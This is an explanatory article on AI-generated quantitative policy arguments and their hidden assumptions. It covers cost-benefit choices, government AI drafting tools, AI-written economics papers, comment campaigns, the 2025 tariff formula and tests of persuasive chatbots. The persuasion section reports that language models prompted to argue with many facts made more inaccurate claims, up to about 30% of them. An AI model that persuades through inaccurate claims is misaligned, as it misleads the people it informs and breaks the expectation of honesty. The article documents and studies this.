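# AI-generated quantitative arguments in policy disputes and their hidden assumptions

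## What a quantitative policy argument is made of

A quantitative policy argument is a case for or against a public measure that rests on a calculated number, such as the lives a safety rule would save, the yearly cost of a ban, or the return on each dollar of a subsidy. Economists, civil servants, companies and campaigners have produced such arguments for decades. People on all sides of policy disputes now also ask language models for them. Language models are AI systems trained on text that answer written requests and can write and run calculations. The requester (the person or body that asks for the analysis) can get something resembling a consultant's report within minutes, and may put its result into a post, a report or an official file.

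Whether a person or an AI produces it, a quantitative policy argument has the same seven parts: a question, the options compared, a list of effects, a formula, the inputs, the calculation and a headline number. Most readers see only the headline number. The choices that produced it are in the other six parts, and they are easiest to see in an example with small numbers.

### A safety rule, from question to headline

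In a fictional example, forty depots store a toxic gas near towns, and a government is considering a rule requiring every depot to install automatic shut-off valves. Other people give analysts questions like whether to adopt this rule. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's manual for comparing policy options, offers a framework for finding the best way to reach an objective and leaves both the objective and the decision to others.

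The options here are to adopt the rule or do nothing. Doing nothing is the baseline, which *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Polarized Times* (Gould 2023) defines as the situation that would result without the regulation. The only effects listed are the cost of the valves and the deaths they prevent.

The analyst uses cost-benefit analysis as the formula, expressing as many of the policy's effects as possible in money and then subtracting the costs from the benefits. Gould describes the result, called the net benefits, as "a single number" for judging a proposed regulation. The policy passes if that number is above zero.

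The argument uses the following inputs. The valves cost $50 million upfront and work for 20 years. They reduce the chance that one of the depots has a major leak from 2% to 1% a year. A major leak kills 40 people.

The analyst converts a risk of deaths into a number by taking the expected value, the probability of a harm times its size. Without valves that is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 deaths a year, and with valves it is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so the rule averts 0.4 expected deaths a year, or 8 over the valves' 20-year life. This is an average over many possible futures and may not resemble any of them. If each year's risk is independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that no leak would happen in those 20 years even without valves, in which case the $50 million would save nobody.

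The next step needs a price. The value of a statistical life is what a group would pay for small cuts in the risk of death that together prevent one expected death. The standard arithmetic appears in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of answers to common questions from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each of 100,000 people would pay, on average, $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group, that cut in risk means one fewer death on average. The group would therefore pay

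$$100{,}000 \text{ people} \times 100 \text{ dollars} = 10 \text{ million dollars}$$

for one statistical life. The figure is not what anybody would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and EPA has proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction" because the usual one sounds like a mugger's demand. At $10 million, the valves' 0.4 expected deaths averted are worth $4 million a year.

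But the cost falls today and the benefits arrive over two decades. Analysts make the two comparable by discounting, which means reducing future amounts by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. The result is the present value. For a net benefit that arrives in year *t*, with discount rate *r*,

$$PV = \frac{\text{expected benefits at } t - \text{expected costs at } t}{(1+r)^t}$$

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives two reasons for the practice. People prefer good things sooner, and people in the future will probably be richer, so that an extra pound will do less for them. At 3%, $100 in year 20 counts for about $55 today. Applying that rate to the valves and adding up the years gives

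$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} \frac{4}{1.03^t} \approx 59.5 \text{ million dollars}$$

Subtract the $50 million and the headline is ready: the valve rule would bring net benefits of $9.5 million.

### The choices behind the $9.5 million

That calculation contains no errors, but at nearly every step the analyst could have made a different, defensible choice. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the others the same.

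| Part | Choice in the example | Another defensible choice | Net benefits of the valve rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Valves or nothing | Add yearly inspections as a third option | +$9.5 million, but inspections give +$20.8 million |
| Baseline | Old tanks stay in use, so the yearly risk is 2% without valves and 1% with them | Old tanks are retiring anyway, so it is 1.6% without valves and 0.8% with them | −$2.4 million |
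| Effects | Deaths from leaks only | Valves trip falsely, and the extra truck trips kill 0.1 people a year | −$5.4 million |
| Input | A statistical life is worth $10 million | It is worth $5 million | −$20.2 million |
| Input | Valves last 20 years | They last 15 | −$2.2 million |
| Input | Discount rate of 3% | 7% | −$7.6 million |

The example deliberately uses a rule whose benefits are close to its costs. A rule whose benefits were ten times its costs would pass under every row, and many real disputes may be like that. Readers can't tell from the headline which kind of case they are looking at.

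In the first row, unlike the others, the valve rule still passes but is no longer the best option. The inspections cost $1 million a year and reduce the yearly risk to 1.4%. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a White House primer for US agencies, calls for considering a range of alternatives, including not regulating, and generally choosing the one with the highest net benefits. An analyst who compares a favored measure only with doing nothing can report positive net benefits even if the measure is a poor choice.

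How well analysts can estimate the baseline and the probabilities depends largely on the kind of event. Gould notes that experts are good at projecting how often some things happen, but that the probability and size of financial crises, pandemics or terrorist attacks are exceptionally hard to estimate. A leak that no depot has yet had is closer to the second group, so "2%" may be little more than a guess. For the price, the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* illustrates the same definition with $50 a person instead of $100, which halves the value of a life. Real analysts have to choose whose willingness to pay to measure, and how.

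The formula itself contains two more choices that a table of inputs would not show. Expected value treats a 1% chance of 40 deaths the same as a steady loss of 0.4 lives a year. Someone who thinks a single disaster is worse than the same number of deaths in scattered accidents would want a different formula. Adding everything up also ignores who pays and who gains. The depots' customers might pay the $50 million through higher prices while the neighbors get the safety. EPA explains that a policy passes if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even if they never do, and says that such an analysis therefore typically needs other information beside it.

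### Where a discount rate comes from

Governments revise the discount rate, even though it looks more like a fact one could look up than any other input. US federal guidance from 2003 used rates of 3% and 7%, the second reflecting the return on private capital. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the 2023 revision of that guidance, explains that the revision introduced a central rate of 2% and replaced the 7% rate with another method. The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In the valve example, the rule has net benefits of $15.4 million at a 2% rate, but under the reinstated guidance it passes at one official rate and fails at the other.

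The British rate is instructive because its makers show their working. Until this autumn it was 3.5%, from the formula

$$r = \delta + \mu g + L$$

Here δ stands for society's impatience (0.5%), μ for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer (1), *g* for expected growth in consumption per person (2%) and *L* for the risk of catastrophe (1%). *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) re-examined each term for the Treasury. Freeman and Groom lowered growth to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25, dropped *L* from this part of the sum and subtracted 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters. The result was 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice. They then added 1% for the riskiness of public projects. The government adopted the resulting 3% as its headline rate in its autumn Budget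 (University of York, 2026).

Each of those steps is a reasonable judgment. Freeman and Groom also give a plausible range for each term. With every term at the low end, the rate before the 1% for project risk is 0%; with every term at the high end, it is about 3.1%. With the 1% added, the valve rule's net benefits fall from $22.2 million at the lowest rate to $3.8 million at the highest. Within this range, the discount rate changes the size of the net benefits almost sixfold, but they stay positive.

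They nevertheless advise against testing an appraisal at several discount rates, and recommend a single stated rate for projects of a given length and risk. Individual analyses then don't show the judgment behind the rate, but departments can't choose whichever rate suits their project, and anyone can read the reasoning in one public document. An analyst with no such manual to follow, whether human or AI, can choose the rate that suits the project, and readers have no public document explaining the choice.

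### What makes an assumption hidden

A hidden assumption is a choice that affects the verdict and that a reader of the result cannot see. If the valve report opened with "assuming that a statistical life is worth $10 million", that choice would still decide the outcome, but it would not be hidden, because a reader could see it and argue with it. If the analyst had silently rounded $59.51 million to $59.5 million, that would not count either, because the rounding would not change the verdict.

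How visible a choice is depends on the reader. An engineer with the full spreadsheet can find the 20-year lifetime that a legislator's one-page summary leaves out. Some choices don't appear even in the spreadsheet because they are omissions, such as inspections that nobody costed or truck trips that nobody listed. These are the hardest to catch because a reader has to think of them unprompted.

A hidden assumption can still be correct, and the 2% risk may be exactly right. An analyst may also make an assumption without noticing, by following the usual practice of the field or copying last year's template.

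Mistakes are different from assumptions. HM Treasury warns against adding the inflation rate to the discount rate when the amounts already exclude inflation. If the valve analyst did this with inflation at 2%, the discount rate would rise from 3% to 5%, and the $9.5 million gain would become a loss of about $150,000. Anyone with the inputs and a calculator could prove that this was an error, but no calculation could show that 3% was the wrong rate or that the inspections belonged among the options.

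### When a language model does the work

A requester might ask only, "Is the valve rule worth it?" That gives the language model one of the seven parts, the question, and perhaps a hint of the options, and the model fills in the rest.

The model typically first produces a plan that sets the list of effects and the formula. If it has access to a search engine, it runs queries, reads some of the results and extracts figures from them. If it finds no suitable figure or cannot search, it can still produce one from patterns in its training text. It then writes and runs a short program, and composes tables and prose around the output. The finished document may list the sources and state some of the assumptions, especially if the requester asked for them.

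Running code mainly prevents errors in the calculation, where mistakes are already easiest to prove. A program multiplies 0.01 by 40 correctly whether or not 0.01 is a sensible number. The economist who chose a 20-year lifetime for the valves could at least notice making that choice, while someone who requests an analysis and receives it finished may never learn that a choice was needed.

### Human analyses have the same anatomy

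All of these parts predate AI. Gould documents that every US administration since the early 1980s has either ordered agencies to carry out cost-benefit analysis of regulations or kept a predecessor's order in force. Britain's Green Book plays a similar role. Those human-written analyses carry assumptions too. Gould finds that the two American parties disagree about the discount rate, whether to count effects abroad, and how to treat the distribution of gains and losses. Each party has an incentive to back the approach that makes its own policies look more beneficial. The method is flexible enough that administrations have sometimes taken opposite actions and each claimed positive net benefits.

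The most basic assumption is that unlike things can be expressed in money, which agencies often can't or don't do. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, the White House budget office reviewed 30 major rules in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that only transfer federal funds, and 36.7% of them did not quantify either costs or benefits. Officials described such effects in words instead. A regulator can then treat the unpriced effects as negligible or as decisive, and The Regulatory Review complains that outsiders have no clear guideline for determining which the regulator did.

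## How AI-written numbers reach public debate

A calculation affects a policy dispute only once someone presents it to policymakers or voters. Officials do this when they draft rules, and think tanks, commentators, consultants and organizers of letter campaigns do it from outside government. Any of them can now use a language model, but the evidence that they have done so is good in some cases and thin in others.

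### Government drafting

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on slides from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the office President Trump had set up to shrink the federal government. The slides described an AI tool for deciding which federal rules to abolish. According to *WaPo*, a Public Citizen blog post that excerpts the report, the tool would go through about 200,000 regulations to find those the law no longer required. Before that analysis, DOGE expected about 100,000 of them to be worth trimming. It wanted to eliminate half of all federal mandates by January 2026.

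More detail came out in 2026, after the legal group Democracy Forward obtained records of a version named SweetREX, which DOGE had pitched to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) the previous summer. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) contains the slides and the instructions for staff. The tool checks each section of a regulation against the law behind it and recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it. Staff mark in a spreadsheet whether they agree, and the software drafts the proposed rule from their answers. After the public comments on the proposal, the software groups the comments by argument. Staff pick the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software drafts it.

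The procedure favors deletion. DOGE told staff that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". An employee has to write three or four sentences of justification to keep a section that the tool would delete, but only about one to delete a section that the tool would keep. One of the nine criteria that count against a regulation is that its costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits, based on a high-level policy consideration". This is the conclusion of a cost-benefit analysis, but the criterion includes no formula, price or discount rate for reaching it.

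DOGE also promised in its sales pitch that the drafts would include "basic economic impact", with "complex economic impact" to follow in about a month. That promise is the closest the records come to an AI-written economic analysis of a rule.

The pitch's headline number was a 93% saving in time. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports one estimate of that size, that reviewing more than 100,000 public comments would take 2.4 hours instead of about 36. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, even for rules that the department wanted to issue quickly. Replacing only the 36-hour figure with a longer one would make the saving look larger. But if DOGE misjudged how long the work takes people, it may also have misjudged what the work involves, which would make the 2.4-hour figure doubtful too.

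It is unclear how much the tool affected regulation. *DOGE has built an AI tool* (Geek News Central, 2025) relays the *Post*'s report that the slides credited the tool with decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections at HUD and with all the deregulation drafting at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the *Post* that AI had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, perhaps more than 1,000. But a person familiar with the records told FedScoop that they don't show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's advice, and HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool. Democracy Forward only infers from the terms of its records request that AI produced the spreadsheets described in one of the documents.

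In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in a topic, and Gemini returned something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing.

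According to meeting notes, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones. "We want good enough," he said. "We're flooding the zone." He wanted draft rules ready for White House review within 30 days of the idea, because a first draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes.

The 80% to 90% figure came with no explanation of how it was calculated, so it could be a share of the words, the hours or the decisions. The presenter also reportedly called most of the content of the preambles to the department's rules "word salad". American agencies use the preamble to explain their reasons for a rule, usually with a summary of the expected costs and benefits, so a drafter who regards it as filler has little reason to check its numbers.

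ProPublica found one product of the plan, a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule that a staff member said AI had helped draft. Two of the administration's top technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". ProPublica's report does not mention the economic analyses behind the department's rules.

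Since then, AI has spread to other agencies, but mostly for other tasks. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes several agencies that use or test AI, mainly to handle public comments; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool for analyzing them. Newhouse (2026) reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that by July, concern was growing that AI would make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

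None of these accounts identifies a federal rule whose economic analysis a language model wrote, but there is direct evidence of AI use in federal economic research. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, who wrote in October 2026 that he had built AI tools at two federal offices and that economists there could now do research "better and more quickly". The remark doesn't link this research to any particular rule, though it would be surprising if none of it had ever been used in one. Outsiders can't easily check, which is partly why *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) urges advocates to press the Transportation Department to disclose where it has used AI.

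### Commentators, think tanks and consultants

The best-documented case outside government is Econvitals, a free website of economic data and commentary that Jason Furman opened in October 2026 and publicized himself. Furman is a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House's economics staff, under President Obama. He built the site on the side, with far more help from the language model Claude than from his research assistants. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, estimates that work on this scale used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget.

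Furman has also built a system that writes whole research papers. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman, 2026), he told the podcast's host, Scott Wallsten, that he had requested a paper on the morning of the recording, November 18. He typed one sentence asking how an increase in Britain's minimum wage had affected jobs, incomes and poverty, then taught a class and had lunch. Three hours after the request, he had a 90-page paper. Wallsten said that a year earlier such a paper would have taken a trained economist, probably with an assistant, several months.

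*AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman 2026) describes how Claude turns a topic into a finished paper. Claude picks a question within the topic, reads the literature and gathers data. Before it sees any results, it writes and time-stamps a plan for the analysis, which makes it harder to change the method later to get a more appealing result. It then runs the analysis, writes the paper and submits it to simulated referees. Finally, it checks every number, quotation and citation against its source and packages the data and programs so that others can rerun them, which is more than many human papers come with.

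These checks mainly target mistakes. Furman told Irwin that with fact-checking agents the output is "completely reliable" and factually better than any human's. Even if that is right, a number can match its source exactly and still be a poor choice for the question, as the valve analyst's 20-year lifetime might be. The simulated referees can object to such choices, but the published papers have had no human reviewer, and Furman warns that they are unverified experiments, may contain mistakes and do not represent his views.

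One of the five papers Furman has posted bears on a current dispute over whether data centers raise their neighbors' electricity bills. Its prompt, about 200 words long, specified the data, the statistical methods and the kind of economic model to build. Claude compared 182 American counties before and after their first data center opened, and found no detectable change in household electricity prices over the following six years. The central estimate was a fall of about 0.4%, but a more cautious range runs from about −5% to +4.6%, or from about $7 less to $7 more on a monthly bill of $150. The headline "AI study finds that data centers don't raise bills" would fit the central estimate but omit the range, and attributing the finding to Furman would also misreport him.

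Consultants have less reason to advertise their use of AI, since clients pay them for expert labor. In 2025 Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained invented references, and disclosed the use of a language model in a corrected version. The errors that became public were in citations and quotations, not in a cost-benefit calculation. Irwin lists consultancies and think tanks among the organizations whose work AI can now largely do. This makes wide use likely, but it doesn't show that any particular firm has used AI.

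### When an analysis takes three hours

Cheap analysis helps people who could never afford a consultant. A neighborhood group near one of the toxic-gas depots could get its own estimate of the valve rule, or rerun the government's figures with a different valve lifetime. This is a gain because one side has often won simply by being the only one with numbers.

It also makes it cheap to keep asking. Suppose that a policy is a poor one, but that defensible choices would make one analysis in five come out in its favor. A lobby that can pay for a single study has a 20% chance of getting a favorable one. If it can order ten, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one is favorable is

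$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A lobby can get ten AI-written studies in thirty hours if each takes three hours and they run one after another. It can then publish one and say nothing about the other nine. The ten results may not be fully independent, since runs of the same language model may share assumptions, though a requester can reduce this overlap by varying the wording of the request. Rich clients could always commission several studies from human consultants and publish only one, but AI lets anyone with a subscription do the same, without any consultants knowing about the unpublished results.

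Furman told Irwin that "any idiot could write 300 papers a year now." He said the papers would be fine and factually correct, but he hoped economists would write better papers instead of more. Wallsten asked how anyone will decide which studies to believe if every side in a policy dispute can produce competent-looking ones overnight. Language models also make checking easier, because a reader can ask one to critique a paper or rerun its programs, but it can rerun only what the requester published.

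Fewer people may also be involved in producing each number. Furman (2026) estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers' staff of about 35 did when he ran it. He thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of his own first job there, which was mostly short analyses, memos and drafts. In jobs like that, someone chooses a baseline and has to defend it to a colleague.

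Many of Furman's former colleagues disagreed with him. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council under President Biden, argued that its work was highly tailored and that human staff could sense what their audience needed. White House officials, he wrote in a passage that Irwin quotes, want to know how a data release "fits into our narrative, our agenda". A staff economist can push back on such a request, but what officials wanted evidently influenced human analysis. Mulligan expected a different outcome. In his offices, faster research raised demand for research so much that they needed more economists.

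### Organized public comments

American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule, and campaigns have long submitted them in bulk. The most prominent recent case involved gas heaters in southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people. The district proposed that manufacturers raise electric heat pumps to 90% of their sales by 2036 and pay fees on the gas appliances they still sold. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, and its board rejected them 7 to 5 in June 2025.

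Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy software, to generate the comments. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura quotes Klink as saying the platform "made the ultimate difference".

CiviClick's use of AI in the campaign is disputed. The *Los Angeles Times* report that began the controversy, which Government Technology reprinted, attributed the messages to a platform "powered by artificial intelligence". CiviClick describes itself that way, but a company can sell AI features and still send out letters that a person wrote. CiviClick's chief executive denied to both the *Times* and Takemura that it had used AI in this campaign, and a Sierra Club adviser said he was highly skeptical of the denial. Lawmakers who called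 for an investigation wrote only of "potential" AI use, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), and a year after the vote Planning Magazine still wrote that an AI platform "may have helped".

Whether the named senders had agreed to the letters is a separate and arguably more important question. The district contacted 172 of them and received five replies. Two people confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them, so anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172 letters could have been sent without the named sender's approval. The district rightly drew no conclusion about the whole batch. Staff also found some odd signs, including several messages from one address under different names and an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

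Two other campaigns follow the same pattern. Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area denied sending comments opposing air-quality rules, which were submitted through Speak4, a firm that also advertises AI. In North Carolina, county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in favor of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed authors had not sent them. In both cases the senders' consent is in doubt and the role of AI is unproven.

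These campaigns also introduced a count of letters into the debate. Treating 20,000 comments as 20,000 opponents assumes that each letter represents a different person who holds that view. The district estimated that the rules would bring $25 billion in health savings and save about 2,500 lives by 2053. That is $10 million per life, the same value as in the valve example, so the two figures may largely count the same deaths twice.

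If agencies rely on language models to read comments, one model may sort comments that another wrote. A tool that groups comments by argument, as SweetREX does, might not flag that several came from the same address.

### Why answers full of claims persuade

A number can enter a debate without changing minds. In the largest experiment on this question, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a fixed position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or giving facts and evidence. A control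 group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect was the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards.

Arguing with facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

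Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and a model that makes more claims may also write longer or more confident answers.

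A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the explanation more directly by comparing newer models with champion debaters, who had prepared and could win cash. The AI was more persuasive, and still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had trained against it. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 50, its lead disappeared. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it provided, although the restriction changed length and speed together. After training, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, this should have gained them only about half a point, too little to show up clearly in a study of that size. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

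Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In the 2025 experiments, a fact-checking model whose ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers judged 81% of all claims accurate. For GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, the share was 62% when it was told to argue with facts and 78% under the other strategies. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the average rose to 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, which means between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. These rates are for models available by May 2025, and current ones may do better.

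The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded participants. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues explicitly told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model prompted to supply many facts runs short of accurate ones, and participants mostly didn't notice.

The experiment counted fact-checkable claims of every kind, so a probability, a cost in dollars and the date of a law each added one to the total. It did not test the effect of numbers separately, so the results don't show whether a precise figure persuades more than a vague claim, though that is plausible. They also don't show how a long report affects its readers, because the only written texts in the comparison were 200-word messages. Conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than those messages. Most people probably encounter a 90-page paper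 through a sentence in somebody else's argument or a chatbot's answer based on it.

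## How a language model chooses the formula and the inputs

Any calculation starts with choosing a formula, which sets out how quantities are related, and the inputs that go into it. A user who leaves both choices to the language model may still choose the formula without noticing, because the wording of the request can determine it.

In the valve example, three questions lead to three different calculations, all arithmetically correct. "Is the rule worth it?" calls for a cost-benefit analysis, which gave net benefits of $9.5 million. "What does it cost to save a life with these valves?" calls for dividing $50 million by the 8 expected deaths averted, which gives $6.25 million and requires no price for a life or discount rate. "How does the cost of the valves compare with the cost of a leak?" calls for comparing $50 million with $400 million (40 deaths at $10 million each), which leaves out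 the probability of a leak.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, so a request that resembles a familiar kind of problem tends to produce the formula usually used for it. Human analysts also tend to choose familiar formulas, and in the best-known dispute over a formula that AI may have supplied, it is hard to tell whether the choice came from a model or a person.

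### The tariff formula of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, taxes on imports from nearly every country. He displayed a board showing the rate each country supposedly charged the United States and a new American tariff of about half that rate.

Cambodia's supposed rate was 97%. Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* traces it to the trade figures for 2024, when the United States sold Cambodia $321.6 million of goods and bought $12.7 billion. Dividing the American trade deficit by American imports gives

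$$\frac{12.7 - 0.3216}{12.7} \approx 0.97$$

Half of that, rounded up, is the 49% tariff that Trump announced for Cambodia. Countries for which the calculation gave less than 10% got a 10% tariff, even if they bought more from the United States than they sold to it.

The government published a longer formula, which the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* explains:

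$$\Delta\tau = \frac{x - m}{\varepsilon \times \varphi \times m}$$

Here *x* stands for American exports to a country, *m* for imports from it and Δτ for the change in the tariff. The parameter φ is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices, and ε is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%. The formula finds the tariff that would shrink imports until they equal exports. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so both disappear from the calculation and only the deficit divided by imports remains. (The office also defines ε as negative and then gives it a positive value, so a reader has to drop a minus sign to get a positive tariff.)

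The office's largest assumption was that persistent trade deficits come from tariffs and other trade barriers. The formula calculates a tariff that would close a trade deficit, but the result appeared on the board as a tariff that the other country was already charging. The office argued that working out the effect of each barrier separately would be "complex, if not impossible", so it used the deficit to stand in for all of them. Under this assumption, a poor country that sews clothes for American shops and can afford few American machines looks highly protectionist even if it has no trade barriers. The Cambodian figures also leave out trade in services, which the Tax Foundation, a research group, argues should matter.

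The halving has no basis in the formula either. On the formula's own terms, half the tariff would close only half the deficit.

### A parameter that changed the rates fourfold

Two days after the announcement, the economists Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted the formula for the sake of argument and checked its inputs. They argued in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) that φ should have been 0.945. The study the trade office cited for its 0.25 had found that tariffs passed almost fully into import prices and much less clearly into retail prices. The office had put a value for retail prices into a formula about import prices.

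The correction lowers the tariffs. At 0.25, a 10% tariff raises import prices by only 2.5%, so only a very high tariff reduces imports much. At 0.945, it raises them by 9.45%, and a tariff about a quarter as high has the same effect. Corinth and Veuger list 57 trading partners with announced rates above 10%. With the corrected value, 45 of them, including China, drop to the 10% minimum, and the highest rate, Lesotho's, falls from 50% to 13.2%.

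The other parameter, ε, was also open to dispute. The Office of the United States Trade Representative acknowledged recent evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run, but used 4 "to be conservative". The Cambodian tariff under each combination is as follows.

| ε (response of imports to price) | φ (share of tariff reaching the price) | Cambodia's supposed tariff | US tariff after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
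| 4 | 0.25 | 97% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 195% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 52% | 26% |

An unnamed White House official answered that people choose cars by the retail prices they pay, and that an ε of 2 would have doubled the tariffs. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) replies that the government's own document defines φ in terms of import prices. Brent Neiman, who co-wrote the study behind the disputed value, agreed with the correction.

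AEI is right that, given the published definitions, 0.25 is the wrong value for φ, and anyone with the cited study could prove it. The choice between 2 and 4 for ε is a judgment. Correcting the parameters would not fix the assumption that deficits measure trade barriers, because that assumption is part of the formula.

### Whether a chatbot supplied the formula

Within a day, people on X noticed that chatbots suggested much the same method. For *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's* in The Verge, Preston asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would bring the deficit with each trading partner to zero. All four suggested some version of dividing the deficit by US imports from that country. Grok and Claude also suggested halving the result. The four answers included warnings, and Gemini's ran to a page, but a user can copy the formula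 without the warnings.

This doesn't show that the White House used AI. The request was for something easy and specified both the quantity to work on and the target, so few formulas fit. A person given the same task could easily choose the same one. Preston also ran the test after the announcement, so a chatbot with web access might have found the formula in the news. Agreement among four chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are trained on much of the same text.

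Better evidence supports a human origin for the formula. *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (Washington Post, 2025) reports that officials spent weeks preparing options, many of them more sophisticated, and that Trump personally picked the simple formula. The *Post* could not establish who proposed it, but found it strikingly similar to a method that Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro published during the first Trump administration, before ChatGPT existed. *Trump finalized reciprocal tariff rates moments before announcement using back-of-envelope math* (Do, 2026) summarizes a later book by two *New York Times* reporters, who write that Trump and Navarro worked out the rates together. Neither account rules out that somebody consulted a chatbot.

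White House spokesman Kush Desai responded by posting the formula on X and writing that officials had "literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers" (Roberts, 2025, *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*). His post did not mention AI. Officials also disagreed about who wrote the formula, at different times crediting the Council of Economic Advisers, the trade office and "someone else in the administration".

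Trump changed the rates a week after announcing them and several times after that. Axios' *Supreme Court says Trump global tariffs are illegal* (2026) reports that the Court struck the tariffs down by six votes to three on February 20, 2026. The case was about whether an emergency-powers law let the president impose them, not about the quality of the formula. A temporary 10% tariff on nearly all countries followed. It expired in July, when new tariffs replaced it on a different legal basis, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Trump Administration Imposes New Section 301 Tariffs on 60 Trading Partners* (2026). CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* reports that the government had refunded businesses more than $100 billion by August.

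### Getting the direction of an effect right

A formula also contains claims about direction, such as that valves reduce leaks or tariffs reduce imports. An error in direction can be worse than a poor input, because it makes the calculation count a benefit as a harm.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tests whether language models know the direction of real policy effects. The test covers 40 policies from 11 countries, and peer-reviewed studies had measured the effect of each. Some of the effects are intuitive and others are counterintuitive. For example, when Israeli day-care centers began fining parents for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

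The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered every case ten times under five differently worded instructions. Of the 8,000 answers, 79.6% were correct.

That average overstates how well the models can predict a policy's effects. They scored 98.7% on 14 policies with yes-or-no questions, but the right answer was always "no", so a program that only printed "no" would have scored 100%. For the other 26, they had to predict whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without the policy. They got 69.3% of these right, compared with 33% for random guessing.

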